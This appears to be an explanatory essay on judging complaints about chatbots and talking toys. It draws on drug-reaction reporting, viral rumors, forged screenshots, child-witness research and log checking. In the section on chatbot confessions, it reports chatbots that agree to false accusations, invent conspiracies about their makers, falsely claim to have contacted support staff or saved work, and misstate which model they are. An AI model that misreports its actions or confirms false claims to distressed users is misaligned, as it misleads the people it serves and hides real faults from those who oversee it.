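Researchers have measured this gap for medicines. Most countries run a *spontaneous reporting system*, to which anyone (or at least any doctor) can report suspected harm from a medicine. Researchers can compare these reports with what they find when they monitor patients directly. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed such comparisons in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 percent, which *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites. So about 6 in 100 reactions reached the authorities, close to the 5 percent in the worked example.

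People report the worst events much more reliably than milder ones in some settings but not in others. Of 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches, only 4 percent reached the national reporting program. At a single Australian center, staff had filed reports for 72 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Doctors know that the reporting channel exists and have a professional reason to use it. No comparable measurement exists for chatbots, but it would be surprising if ordinary users reported more reliably than the Canadian doctors.

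When so many incidents go unreported, a small number of complaints is poor evidence that a problem is small. But under-reporting also makes each complaint less likely to be true, as in the worked example.

### What happened when people checked

*Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) reviewed 52 first reports of suspected drug reactions, 18 years after four leading medical journals published them in 1963. Five came from deliberate investigations, and all five had reasonably established that the drug was the cause. The other 47 were essentially anecdotes. Fourteen of these, or 30 percent, concerned kinds of reaction that a doctor is unlikely to report wrongly, such as immediate reactions, which little else could have caused.

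Less obvious anecdotes need testing, and often nobody tests them. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) describes a 2006 study in which Loke and other colleagues followed up 63 published case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions. Almost six years after the reports were published, 52 had not been evaluated in detail. Controlled studies supported the suspected link in three.

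The newer study examined 56 suspicions, involving 24 drugs, that had come from statistical analysis of pooled reports. No study had confirmed any of them. One suspicion was that certain antiviral drugs cause miscarriage, but a later study found no association between those drugs and bad birth outcomes. Other researchers had cited the original papers a median of seven times without evaluating the suspected reactions in detail. Similarly, in the Toronto case, several outlets repeated the story without having more evidence than the first.

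Anecdotes can still be useful evidence. In *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, Venning (1983) traced how doctors had discovered 18 important drug reactions and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdote. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, go further and argue that some anecdotes can be definitive evidence on their own. But Venning looked back only from known reactions, so the finding doesn't show that anecdotes tend to be true.

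Reports of software security flaws are easier to check, because a maintainer can usually run the code and see whether the flaw exists. Many projects pay a *bug bounty*, a reward for each genuine flaw reported. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has said that more than 15 percent of submissions to its bounty used to be genuine. In 2025, as people began submitting chatbot-written reports, the share fell below 5 percent, and Stenberg ended the bounty in early 2026. If the number of genuine reports stayed the same, the number of false ones more than tripled. Many of the senders may have believed what the chatbot told them about the code.

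curl is probably a pessimistic comparison for a frightened parent. The bounty paid money for success and cost nothing to try, while the parent gets at most a refund. But a developer who offers compensation for disturbing outputs should expect something similar.

### A range to start from

Of the 63 case reports, 11 were evaluated, and 3 of those (27 percent) were true. Researchers may have picked those 11 because they looked promising or easy to refute. The share of all 63 that were true could be anywhere from 5 percent (3 reports), if every unevaluated report was false, to 87 percent (55 reports), if every unevaluated report was true. curl's figure for 2025 is at the bottom of that range.

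Someone who knows only that a report is alarming and uncorroborated could therefore defend a starting probability of anywhere from about 5 to 87 percent that it is true. This range is nearly as wide as the one the invented rates produced, and it rules out both presuming such reports false and treating them as established.

The kind of claim is a better guide to whether a report is true than any of these averages. Most claims that a popular chatbot displayed certain words are probably true, because the user is describing text on a screen from a system known to produce strange text. Reports of what a toy said aloud deserve somewhat less confidence, because the user can't reread speech. Claims about what a company secretly intended deserve among the least. This ranking is a judgment based on reading the complaint files, and a company with logs could instead measure how often each kind of claim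 is true.

### Rumors with a true detail

Many false alarms come from people who believe what they report. An old example is drivers who insist that a car sped up by itself when they had pressed the wrong pedal. People who doubt a report usually ask whether the reporter is lying, but judging whether someone seems honest won't detect these mistakes, even though it will catch some lies.

Thousands of honest people can spread a chain rumor. In early 2014, parents on Facebook passed around a warning that a pedophile was watching children through Talking Angela, a phone app with a cartoon cat that children could chat with. Some versions told readers they would see a man if they looked closely at the cat's eyes, but no man was there. A simple chat program produced the cat's replies, and Outfit7, the company behind the app, denied the story.

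But part of the warning was true. With child mode switched off, the cat did ask children for their names and ages. A careful parent who opened the app to check would have seen this, and might reasonably have started to worry about the warning's other claims.

The app asked every user for a name and age, so the question was just as likely to appear whether or not a pedophile was behind it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds that there was one stay the same. The question did support a more ordinary complaint, that an app with obvious appeal to small children should not ask them for personal details. Outfit7 would have been wise to take that complaint seriously while denying the claim about a pedophile.

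Someone handling a message like this should ask whether the events it describes happened to the sender. The people forwarding the Angela warning had generally not seen the man and were passing on a story about someone else's child. A thousand forwarded copies of a story count as one story, and there may be no first-hand reporter behind it.

The Momo challenge scare began in February 2019, when a mother in Westhoughton, in the north of England, told a local Facebook group that her son had come home upset. Other children at school had told him about Momo, a woman with bulging eyes who supposedly appeared online and ordered children to hurt themselves. Newspapers took up the story, and schools and police forces issued warnings. The image of Momo showed a sculpture by the Japanese artist Keisuke Aiso. The suicide-prevention charity Samaritans and the child-protection charity NSPCC knew of no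 evidence that the challenge had led anyone to self-harm, and YouTube said it had seen no recent evidence of videos promoting it.

The mother had reported accurately that her son was frightened by a story about Momo. As others retold her report, they turned the story into a real event. Many children then saw Momo's face in the warnings. A child who told a parent in March, "I saw Momo on my tablet," could have been accurately describing a picture in a news item, and the parent could then have reported it in good faith as an attack. So it helps to ask what the child saw or heard before asking what it was.

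### Forged screenshots and misheard toys

Deliberate fakes exist and are easy to make. The developer tools in a web browser let anyone replace the words on a page, and a screenshot will then show the new words in the website's own typeface. One complainant in the FTC file lost money to a fake job scheme whose organizers kept posting doctored screenshots of workers withdrawing their earnings. The screenshots had no timestamps or usernames, but this seemed significant to the complainant only afterwards.

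In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results to users across the United States, and within days people were posting screenshots of terrible answers. In a real one, Google recommended putting glue on pizza to keep the cheese from sliding off. Another, in which Google suggested that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge, was forged. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that no such summary about depression had ever appeared.

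Nobody could have told the real glue answer from the forged bridge answer by plausibility, since both were absurd and the real one was arguably sillier. Google had an interest in denying the bridge answer, but its denial carried some weight because Google admitted the glue answer in the same statement. The forgery probably took only one liar, and most of the people who shared it presumably thought it was real. If a company had received 500 complaints about it, nearly all of them would have been honest mistakes.

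Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to limit forgeries by having their scoring model give lower scores to memes, jokes, scams and promotional posts, where fakes are most common. This removes careless forgeries but would do little against one that looks serious. The researchers put more trust in public share links, because the provider hosts the conversation and the user can't edit it. Complainants should therefore send a link instead of a screenshot when they can.

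False reports about toys usually come from mishearing. In 2008 some American parents complained that a Fisher-Price baby doll, Little Mommy Cuddle & Coo, was saying "Islam is the light". Others heard "Satan is king". Fisher-Price said that the only word in the doll's recording was "mama", and that the rest was babble, including a sound that might resemble "night", "right" or "light". The parents were reporting a real sound, but once someone has been told that a sound contains certain words, it can be very hard to hear it any other way.

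Recordings did not help much because they reproduced the ambiguous noise. A better check is to play the sound to several people who have not heard about the complaint and ask them to write down what they hear. If nobody writes "Islam", the parents' version came from expectation.

Fisher-Price could also point to a fixed recording with one word in it. The maker of a toy that runs on a language model can't do this, because the toy can say nearly anything. A parent's claim about such a toy therefore starts out more believable, even though parents are no less likely to mishear than they were in 2008.

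### When the chatbot confesses

Some users treat a chatbot's admissions as evidence, a source of error that hardly existed before chatbots. At least eight of the complaints in FedScoop's file rely partly on such admissions. According to these complaints, ChatGPT said it had ignored a user's privacy settings, three versions of ChatGPT "independently confirmed" that OpenAI had stolen a user's ideas, and Grok said the contract it had been negotiating was a simulation. Gizmodo's complaints include similar cases, such as one from an independent researcher who reported that ChatGPT had said it was dangerous and should be taken off the market.

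These users are honest, and in most cases the chatbot probably did write what they say it wrote. A false report can start when a user notices something odd and asks whether the chatbot has been ignoring the privacy settings. The model has no access to OpenAI's records of how it handles data, so it can't check. It tends to accept the accusation and apologize, as ChatGPT did over the giraffe chief executive it had never recommended. The apology then becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next reply. If the user asks who ordered this, a reply that names a team fits the conversation better than one that takes everything back. After some weeks, the chatbot may have given the user a detailed account of a supposed conspiracy by the company that made it.

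The user who alleged a secret psychological experiment reported that ChatGPT had "ultimately confessed" to the experiment and to the presence of a monitoring team. The user had nearly 5,000 time-stamped screenshots and had counted 405 instances of harm. All the screenshots may be authentic. If so, they prove what ChatGPT wrote, but they are almost no evidence of whether the team existed. They are some evidence of a real fault, since a chatbot should not tell a distressed person that a team is watching them.

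A chatbot's confession is weak evidence if the chatbot would often confess to a false accusation too. Suppose, for illustration, that under persistent questioning a chatbot confesses 80 percent of the time when the accusation is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 60, or about 1.3, so a confession would raise a probability of 1 percent to about 1.3 percent. For the user who got confessions from three versions of ChatGPT, the combined ratio would be about 2.4 if the confessions were independent, but they were not, because the same person had put the same accusation to three closely related models.

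Chatbots are unreliable even about their own names. One complainant accused Anthropic of charging for its newer models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while secretly supplying the older Sonnet 3.5. A main piece of evidence was that the model kept identifying itself as Sonnet 3.5. Models often make this mistake because the text they learned from discusses earlier models and not the one being trained. Anthropic's billing and server records could settle the question, unlike the model's claims about itself.

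A chatbot's admission is useful as evidence when it can be checked. A chronically ill user in Pennsylvania told the FTC that ChatGPT had promised to save hours of writing and had claimed to be contacting human support staff every hour. It later admitted that it had done neither. This is believable because most of the files came back blank or in fragments when the user asked for them. ChatGPT then added that it had knowingly caused harm because it was programmed to put the brand before the customer's well-being. The user reported both admissions in the same tone, but the blank files are not evidence for the second.

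Another complainant handled a chatbot's statements better, using the company's own privacy policy as evidence against them. DeepSeek's chatbot had promised "No logs. No hidden tracking," but the policy said that DeepSeek collected chat histories, and the user complained about the contradiction.

One complaint in the file is hard to classify. A parent who had been talking to ChatGPT after a son's funeral reported that it "confessed" to having made a joke about sexually assaulting a child. ChatGPT may have made such a joke and admitted it. It may instead have written something clumsy, then accepted the parent's description of it when challenged. Or it may have confessed to a joke it never made. In every case it told a grieving parent something horrible, so OpenAI would have had a fault to fix. The parent had deleted the conversations but kept screenshots. An investigator should first ask for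 any screenshots of the messages just before the confession, because they would probably show which explanation is right.

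## Children and other reporters who are easily disbelieved

One night in 2019, a three-year-old in Seattle called down to her parents that a voice was talking to her. She told her mother, Jo, that a man had said, "Jayden, I love you." Jo was sure it was someone outside or a talking stuffed animal, but the girl was just as sure that the voice came from the baby monitor, a Wi-Fi camera. By the time the parents spoke to KING 5, a local television station, they believed that a stranger had hacked the camera.

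Neither parent heard the voice, but they found that the camera, which normally pointed down into the crib, had turned to face the room. They remembered that it had reset itself and moved oddly before. John's mother had heard a voice upstairs the week before and thought nothing of it. An online search turned up reports from 2018 that cameras of the same brand, Fredi, could be hacked. Nobody outside the family confirmed anything about that night. The seller did not answer the parents or the station, the Seattle police apparently never wrote a report, and the complaint to the FBI went into an automated system.

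The grandmother is probably the best witness after the child, because she heard a voice before anyone had mentioned hackers, though her account would be stronger if she had told somebody at the time. An intruder could have turned the camera, but a cheap camera that keeps resetting itself could also have turned on its own. The reports from 2018 raise the base rate.

A support agent who read only that a three-year-old had heard a man in the baby monitor would probably have blamed a dream or her imagination, and a dream is hard to rule out. But the girl rejected two other explanations her mother offered. Small children's false accounts often come from an adult, whereas this girl was contradicting her mother.

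### Sam Stone

Most research on child witnesses grew out of child abuse cases, in which the child's word is often the main evidence. In one of the best-known experiments, described in *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports* (Leichtman and Ceci, 1995), a man called Sam Stone visited 176 children aged three to six at their day-care centers. He said hello, remarked that he liked the story the teacher was reading, walked around the room and waved goodbye. The visit took about two minutes, and he didn't damage anything.

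The researchers divided the children into four groups by classroom. One group heard nothing about Sam Stone before his visit and had four neutral interviews in the month after it. A second group had the same interviews, but first heard 12 stories in which he was kind and very clumsy. In one, he broke a Barbie doll's arm. A third group heard no stories, but had four interviews with misleading questions based on the premise that he had ripped a book and dirtied a teddy bear, such as "When Sam Stone got that bear dirty, did he do it on purpose?" The fourth group got both the stories and the misleading questions. Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer asked every child to tell everything that had happened, then asked about the book and the bear, and gently challenged any child who claimed to have seen the damage.

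These are the results for the three- and four-year-olds. The first column of figures counts children, and the others mostly count answers.

| What the adults had done | Volunteered a misdeed | Said it happened when asked | Claimed to have seen it | Insisted when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral interviews only | 0% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Stories about a clumsy man | 0% | 37% | 18% | 10% |
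| Misleading questions | 21% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Stories and misleading questions | 46% | 72% | 44% | 21% |

The five- and six-year-olds did better, but 30 percent of those who got both the stories and the misleading questions still volunteered something false. No child of any age in the neutral group volunteered anything false, even after four earlier interviews. Asking repeatedly did little harm as long as the questions didn't supply an answer.

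A rumor like the Momo scare affects a whole school the way the stories affected the second group. If a parent who has heard the rumor then asks, "Did your tablet say something nasty to you?", the child is in the same position as the fourth group. Older children don't always remember more accurately. *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* (2023) describes a study in which six-year-olds were more accurate than older children at remembering thieves who didn't fit gender stereotypes, because the older children had firmer ideas of what a thief is like. A ten-year-old who has seen several films about evil robots might likewise fill in more details than a four-year-old would.

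The Seattle parents were impressed that their daughter's story stayed the same all week. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because false accounts persist too. In the Sam Stone study, younger children who had given one false answer gave another 36 percent of the time, rising to 49 percent after two false answers. The girl's refusal to accept the talking toy on the first night counts for more, because it came before anyone had a week to discuss hackers in front of her.

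### Open questions and leading ones

Psychologists used to argue about whether child witnesses are reliable, but according to Ceci and Bruck's *Suggestibility of the Child Witness* (1993), both sides accepted that children can be highly accurate if the adults around them don't try to bias what they say. Researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) based an interview protocol on this principle, and police and social workers now use it in several countries. According to *Forensic Interview Techniques in Child Sexual Abuse Cases* (2023), the interviewer first explains the ground rules, gets to know the child, and has the child practice by describing an ordinary recent event. The interviewer then asks for a free account of the event under investigation before asking focused questions.

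The protocol sorts questions by how much of the answer the adult supplies. "Tell me everything that happened" is an *invitation*. "You said he gave you a hat. Tell me more about the hat" is a *cued invitation*, which uses only what the child has already mentioned. A *directive* question asks for one detail, such as the color of the hat. An *option-posing* question offers the answers ("Was it red?"), and a *suggestive* one assumes something the child never mentioned. The US Office of Justice Programs gives "Where were his clothes?" as a better question than "Were his clothes on the floor?"

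Brown, Lamb and colleagues (2013), in *The NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol*, tested the method on 128 children aged five to seven, four to six weeks after staging an event for them. The researchers knew what had happened, so they could check every detail. About 88 percent of what the children said in reply to invitations was correct, compared with about 80 percent for suggestive prompts. The gap is much smaller than the Sam Stone results would suggest, and replies to suggestive prompts were even slightly more accurate than replies to cued invitations. A likely reason is that a question that assumes something does the most damage when the assumption is false and the adult keeps repeating it.

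The order of topics mattered too. The interviewers also asked about an event that had never happened. Children who were asked about it first got 77 percent of the details of the real event right, compared with 85 percent for the other children. A parent who begins by asking about the worst thing the toy might have said could therefore make the rest of the child's account less accurate.

Even the best interview protocol can't make a child's account reliable if the interview starts from a false premise. When Magnusson and colleagues (2020) interviewed preschoolers about an invented experience, 31.1 percent at first agreed that they remembered it, and 15.6 percent went on to describe it in more than 40 details. The NICHD protocol and a newer method produced equally poor results. If a parent has already told a child that the toy threatened her, a skilled interviewer the following week may get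 a long, fluent description of a threat that never occurred.

All these experiments were mainly about what somebody did, whereas complaints about chatbots and talking toys are mostly about what something said. *Children's Conversational Memory Regarding a Minor Transgression and a Subsequent Interview* (2019) describes research on children's memory for conversations as limited. Accuracy may well be lower than 88 percent for the exact wording of a sentence, which many adults can't reproduce either.

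### Whether adults can tell

People talking to a child often feel they can tell whether the child is being truthful. Jennifer Gongola, Nicholas Scurich and Jodi Quas combined 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged statements by 1,858 children. *Detecting Deception in Children* (Gongola, 2016), an earlier version of the work, describes the usual setups. In one, a researcher tells a child not to peek at an exciting toy, leaves the child alone with it, and later asks whether the child peeked. In another, an adult coaches a child to describe a museum visit or a dog bite that never happened. Other adults then watch videos of the children and guess who is lying.

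Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, which summarizes research published in 2017, reports that adults judging whether children were lying were right 54 percent of the time. They correctly accepted 63.8 percent of true statements but caught only 47.5 percent of lies and believed the other 52.5 percent. An adult's belief in a child's statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (63.8 divided by 52.5). If the statement is equally likely to be true or a lie, an adult's belief should raise the chance that it is true from 50 to 55 percent, and an adult's disbelief should lower it to 43 percent. Developers should not close a case because of an adult's impression of whether the child is honest.

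Social workers, police officers and teachers did slightly better than students, but Gongola told Live Science that this advantage is "really slim" (*Adults Usually Can't Catch Kids in a Lie*). More confident judges were also a little more accurate. Most of the adults had never met the children, and Gongola said parents or teachers might do better with children they know. A mother's remark that her son never makes things up may therefore be better evidence than a support agent's impression of him, though these experiments can't show how much better.

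The meta-analysis left out children who were sincerely mistaken, and they may be even harder to spot. Leichtman and Ceci showed videos of three preschoolers to 119 researchers and clinicians who worked on children's testimony. All three children came from the group that had received both the stories and the misleading questions. One girl said, correctly, that Sam Stone had come in, said hello and walked around. The professionals rated her the least credible of the three. They gave the highest rating to a three-year-old who described him throwing things, ripping the book and dirtying the bear. Three hand-picked videos are a small test, but the researchers got the same result from more than 1,500 other mental health professionals. The girl with the false story talked for three times as long and gave far more detail than the accurate girl, who had little to describe because not much had happened.

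### What children think is inside the device

A child can also hear a device correctly but misunderstand what it is. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023) surveyed Scottish schoolchildren aged 6 to 11 on whether Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, thinks, remembers them, has feelings and is smarter than adults or scientists. Most of the children overestimated how intelligent voice assistants are, and many were unsure whether the assistants have feelings. In a 2012 study by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which a technician was secretly controlling. An experimenter then sent the robot into a closet while it protested that this was unfair. Most of the participants thought that Robovie had feelings and could be their friend.

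Children's beliefs about a device can lead to particular errors in their complaints. A child who thinks a smart speaker has feelings may report that it was angry with her when it had only repeated an error message in a flat voice. A child who thinks the speaker is cleverer than a scientist may conclude that it has been spying on him because it named his school, having forgotten that he mentioned the school last week. Both children would be wrong about why the speaker said what it did, but the words they heard could still be in the log.

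Very young children may not distinguish a voice from a person. The Seattle girl said "the man", which her parents reasonably took to mean a human intruder, but a three-year-old might use the same words for any deep voice, including a recorded one. Her words are decent evidence of how the voice sounded but very poor evidence of who produced it.

Some children will also say nothing. The Scottish researchers asked children whether they told Alexa secrets, and whether they would want their own Alexa fixed if it broke or would accept a replacement. A child who thinks of a toy as a friend has a reason not to report it, because it might be thrown away. Children could therefore be least likely to report the toys they like most.

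### When disbelief is unjust

In 2007, the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term *testimonial injustice* for cases where prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker less than the speaker's reliability warrants, a shortfall called a *credibility deficit*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* illustrates the idea with a scene from *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects Ripley of being involved in her fiancé's disappearance because Ripley has rings that her fiancé had told her he would never take off. Her fiancé's father puts her suspicion down to female intuition, and this prejudice keeps him from considering the physical evidence.

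Fricker accepts generalizing about speakers, because listeners have to judge quickly and reliable generalizations help them. On Fricker's account, the injustice occurs when a listener gives a speaker too little credit because of a prejudice about a social group, held despite the evidence. Giving a speaker too little credit through an innocent mistake is an error, but not this injustice.

Fricker's examples mostly concerned sex, race and class. Burroughs and Tollefsen (2016), in *Learning to Listen*, argue that children are also believed less than they deserve to be. They compare examples from police investigations and courts with research on how reliable child witnesses are. Some of that research clearly supports their argument. Brown and others (2015), in *Can Children Be Useful Witnesses*, conclude that older children give more detail than younger ones, but that accuracy is "surprisingly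 stable with age" when the questions are open-ended.

Bartlett (2018), in *Children and Testimonial Injustice*, accepts that the injustice exists but thinks Burroughs and Tollefsen exaggerate it because they overstate how reliable children are. Bartlett argues that the courtroom data don't quite support them. They also hold that a child becomes a good witness partly through the help of adults, and Bartlett replies that they miss what this implies about how far to believe a child. If the adults have asked leading questions for a week, for example, the listener has good reason to believe the child less. Bartlett also points out that children know little about the world in general. This matters a great deal with devices, because a six-year-old may accurately repeat a sentence about "the cloud" without knowing what it means.

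In a later paper, *Children, credibility, and testimonial injustice* (2022), Bartlett argues that children suffer testimonial injustice anyway, for a different reason. Children probably are less reliable than adults, so believing them somewhat less need not be wrong. The injustice lies mainly in failing to find out what they know by talking with them patiently about what they have said.

This is the most useful position for an agent handling complaints, who can act on it without first deciding how reliable three-year-olds are. It also fits the Sam Stone results. The same age group told no false stories under neutral questioning and a great many under misleading questioning, so an agent who hasn't asked how the adults questioned a child can't know how far to believe the child. Burroughs and Tollefsen, who want adults to become "responsible hearers", would probably give the agent similar advice.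 Their disagreement with Bartlett would matter more once further inquiry was impossible, for instance after the company had deleted the log. They would then want the agent to give the child more benefit of the doubt than Bartlett would.

Elicor and Bussmann (2025), in *Testimonial injustice in the treatment of children's testimonies*, draw a distinction that helps in finding the remedy. They call a dismissal *inconsiderate* if it comes from a mistaken personal assumption or competing demands, and *unjust* if it comes from a bias against children that society reinforces. An agent who closes a parent's ticket unread because 200 others are waiting has been inconsiderate, and more staff might solve the problem. But if the company's training manual tells agents to treat anything a child reports as imagination, the dismissals are unjust, and any new agents will be taught the same bias.

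Children with intellectual disabilities find it harder to give a clear account of an event, and interviewers tend to make their accounts more muddled by asking them fewer open questions. *Narrative skill and testimonial accuracy in typically developing children and those with intellectual disabilities* (2018) compared how coherently 109 children, 44 of them with a mild or moderate disability, described an event they had taken part in. Children with lower mental ages, and particularly those with a disability, left out more of the information a listener needs to follow the story. But children who covered more of what happened were also more accurate and harder to mislead, even after the researchers allowed for disability and mental age. A diagnosis is therefore a poor reason to ignore a clear account, though a muddled account is some reason for caution, whoever gives it.

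### Adults in a mental health crisis

Many people who complain about chatbots are adults in serious distress, such as the user in Virginia who feared assassins. According to *What about that violence?* (2026), when people with a psychiatric diagnosis report harm, others may treat the report itself as a symptom. Richard Lakeman, a mental health professional, had a similar experience during a period of mental distress. *The value of doing philosophy in mental health contexts* describes how Lakeman told colleagues about reactions to a psychiatric drug, and they took this less seriously than they had taken Lakeman's word before, even though Lakeman had the same training and was the only person who could feel the drug's effects.

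Edward Harcourt, a philosopher, doubts that Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice fits most such cases. Many patients are not wholly rational while they are ill, so a clinician who believes them less may be judging them fairly, which would not be an injustice. Harcourt uses the example of children to show how the concept could still apply. Clinicians often discount what children tell them. Those who work with children every day ought to know what children can do, so their continued disbelief starts to look like prejudice rather than ignorance. A published reply to Harcourt argues that clinicians can also commit other kinds of testimonial injustice. Whichever of them is right, Harcourt's point that there is "more to being listened to than simply believed", which Elicor and Bussmann quote, still holds.

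Investigators can avoid much of this dispute in complaints about chatbots by asking what the person's illness makes more or less likely. A delusional user is a poor judge of whether assassins are outside, but may be quite able to copy out what is on a screen. An illness can even make it more likely that the reported exchange took place, because people who write to a chatbot about surveillance and murder will receive more replies on those subjects than other users do. If the complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged a delusion, the user's delusion is part of the evidence for the complaint.

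An agent can therefore truthfully tell such a user that the company will look at what the chatbot wrote, without agreeing or disagreeing about the assassins. If the user seems to be in danger, the agent should get help before asking for screenshots.

### How to ask a child about a device

A Texas case recounted by Leichtman and Ceci shows how an inference can replace an observation. In 1987, a girl's testimony that she had seen a man with blood on his shirt and a weapon in his hand helped put him on death row. Her mother had often told her that he was a bad man, and adults had interviewed her repeatedly. Twelve days before his scheduled execution, she swore that she had seen "red stuff" and at first hadn't known "if it was blood or chili". The man worked in a salsa factory, and he eventually went free. If someone had written down "red stuff" at the start and asked how she knew what it was,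 the jury might have heard very different testimony.

Parents can also shape a child's report by asking leading questions. Suppose a six-year-old says her talking bear told her a secret. Her alarmed father asks whether the bear told her not to tell Mommy. She shrugs. He asks again, and she says yes. He asks whether the bear wanted to know where they live, and she says yes to that too. He can now honestly write to the manufacturer that his daughter says her bear asked for their address and told her to hide it from her mother. But he introduced both details himself, and she only mentioned a secret and said yes twice.

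In a better conversation, the father starts with "Tell me about the secret." His daughter says that Bear is lonely when she goes to school. He repeats her words and asks her to tell him more, and she says that Bear told her not to go. He asks what happened just before that, and she says she was putting on her shoes and said bye-bye. He saves a narrower question for last and asks how she knew that Bear was lonely. "He said he'll miss me," she says. She had reasonably inferred the loneliness from hearing something like "Don't go, I'll miss you" just after she said goodbye on a school morning.

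The second complaint is less frightening than the first but much more useful. An engineer can search for those words at that time of day, and a toy that begs a child not to leave for school has a fault worth fixing. An engineer working from the first complaint would look for a question about an address and find none, and the company would probably close the case without fixing the real fault.

The father should write down the child's words and his own questions straight away, or record the conversation on his phone. In *The Accuracy of Mothers' Memories of Conversations With Their Preschool Children* (Bruck, Ceci and Francoeur, 1999), 24 mothers questioned their four-year-olds about a play session and were tested on their memory of the conversation three or four days later. The mothers got the gist right in 88 percent of what they recalled, but recalled only about 35 percent of the relevant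 details their children had given. Even where the gist was right, they misreported how the exchange had gone about a quarter of the time, mostly by confusing what the child had volunteered with what their questions had drawn out. Warning half of the mothers about the memory test made no difference.

A parent's retelling adds its own errors to the child's. If a child gets 88 percent of the details right and a parent passes on 88 percent of those correctly, about 77 percent arrive intact, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. The bigger problem is that an agent reading "she told me the bear asked for our address" can't tell whether the child volunteered this or was answering a parent's question. A complaint form could help by asking what the child said first, in the child's own words, and what the adult had asked just before. It could then ask separately what the family thinks was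 going on.

Parents can still talk to the child, and an early, curious conversation may help the child remember, particularly if the parent has no theory yet. In *When Baby Maisy came to school*, fifteen children aged four and five had a surprise visit to their classroom and talked about it with their mothers the same day. The mothers knew no details and could ask whatever they liked. How much the children told them depended partly on the mothers' style of conversation, and the amount they told predicted how much accurate information they provided later.

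Company staff should seldom question the child. *Beliefs About Children's Memory and Child Investigative Interviewing Practices*, a survey of the Dutch agency that first receives reports of child abuse, found that even its professionals held mistaken beliefs about memory and did not use a research-backed interview method. Support staff at a toy company are unlikely to do better. If what the child first says suggests that a real person has been speaking through the device, as the Seattle girl's account did, the parents should unplug the device, keep it, and leave any further questions to a trained interviewer working with the police.

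## Checking a report against the logs

Suppose the father of the six-year-old writes to the company that makes her talking bear. He reports that Bear said something like "Don't go, I'll miss you" as his daughter put on her shoes for school, and he includes the questions he asked her. If a language model on the company's servers generates the bear's replies, an engineer may be able to find out what it said by checking the logs, in less time than it would take to debate whether to believe the girl.

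### Finding and reading the session

The engineer first needs to find the right session, using the account, device and time. The family may own two bears, or the girl's grandmother may have registered the bear with her own email address. Servers usually keep time in UTC, the international standard, so 7:50 on a winter morning in Chicago appears as 13:50. The father may also have the wrong day, so it is safer to search every morning that week than just a few minutes on Tuesday.

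Before reading the session, the engineer should copy it, along with the sessions just before and after, to storage that automatic deletion doesn't reach, and note who made the copy and when. The engineer should also compute a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file that will come out different if anyone later changes even one letter. The engineer can do all this without believing the father. These steps take a few minutes, and a deleted session usually can't be recovered, so a company can take them on the day any alarming report arrives, even one that sounds silly.

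The engineer then collects everything that could have shaped what the child heard.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Audio from the microphone | What the child said, and sometimes who else was in the room |
| The text that speech recognition made of it | What the model was responding to, mishearings included |
| The model's reply, before and after any filter | Whether the model produced the words, and whether they reached the speaker |
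| System prompt, persona and settings | Whether the company's own instructions called for the behavior |
| Stored memory and earlier conversation | Whether something from another day shaped the reply |
| Model and software versions | Which system to test, and whether an update had just changed it |
| Logins, paired phones and remote commands | Whether somebody outside the family was using the device |

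The settings must be the ones in force that morning, because the company may have rewritten the system prompt afterward. Remote access records are easy to overlook when a complaint is about what the system said, partly because a different team often keeps them. In the Seattle baby monitor case, they would have been the first thing to check.

A colleague who hasn't seen the log should split the complaint into separate claims before anyone compares the two. Otherwise the engineer may be tempted to decide that the father "really meant" whatever the log contains. The engineer should search the log for the meaning of each claim as well as its exact words, because a child who reports "he'll miss me" may have heard "I'm going to be so sad without you." The engineer then marks each claim as matching the log, conflicting with it, or having no entry in it.

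Suppose the log shows that at 7:52 on Wednesday the girl said "bye-bye" and the bear replied, "Aww, don't go! I'll miss you!" These words match the father's report. He gave the day as Tuesday, but the difference hardly matters. The word "lonely" doesn't appear in the log, as expected, because the girl inferred that herself. If the system prompt also includes an instruction to act sad whenever a child leaves, the engineer has probably found the cause and has good reason to think that every bear with the same prompt does this.

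### The Portland Echo

In May 2018, a woman in Portland, Oregon, told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that her family's Amazon Echo speakers had recorded a private conversation and sent it to someone. The woman, who gave only her first name, Danielle, had the speakers in every room to control the heat, lights and security. Two weeks earlier, one of her husband's employees had phoned from Seattle and told them to unplug the devices, saying they had been hacked. He said he had received audio files from inside their house. Her husband didn't believe it until the employee mentioned that they had been talking about hardwood floors. Danielle later listened to the recording herself.

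She called Amazon repeatedly, and an engineer looked into it. By her account, he told her engineers had gone through her logs and "they saw exactly what you said happened", and he apologized about 15 times in half an hour. National outlets picked up the story, including Fortune, which repeated her account of the call in *A Woman Claims Her Amazon Alexa Device Recorded a Conversation* (Pullen, 2018).

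Amazon confirmed the event and attributed it to a series of speech recognition errors, in a statement that WFMY News 2 also printed. According to Amazon, the Echo woke up because a word in the background sounded like "Alexa". It processed the conversation that followed as a request to send a message, and played the prompt "To whom?" aloud. It matched the next stretch of talk to a name in the family's contact list and prompted for confirmation. It then detected "right" in the conversation and sent the recording.

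Danielle had better evidence than most people who complain about a device, since the employee had the audio and could describe it. The logs were still useful because they corrected the employee's explanation, which was that hackers were responsible. If Amazon had checked only for hackers, it could have truthfully told Danielle that there had been no intrusion and closed the case.

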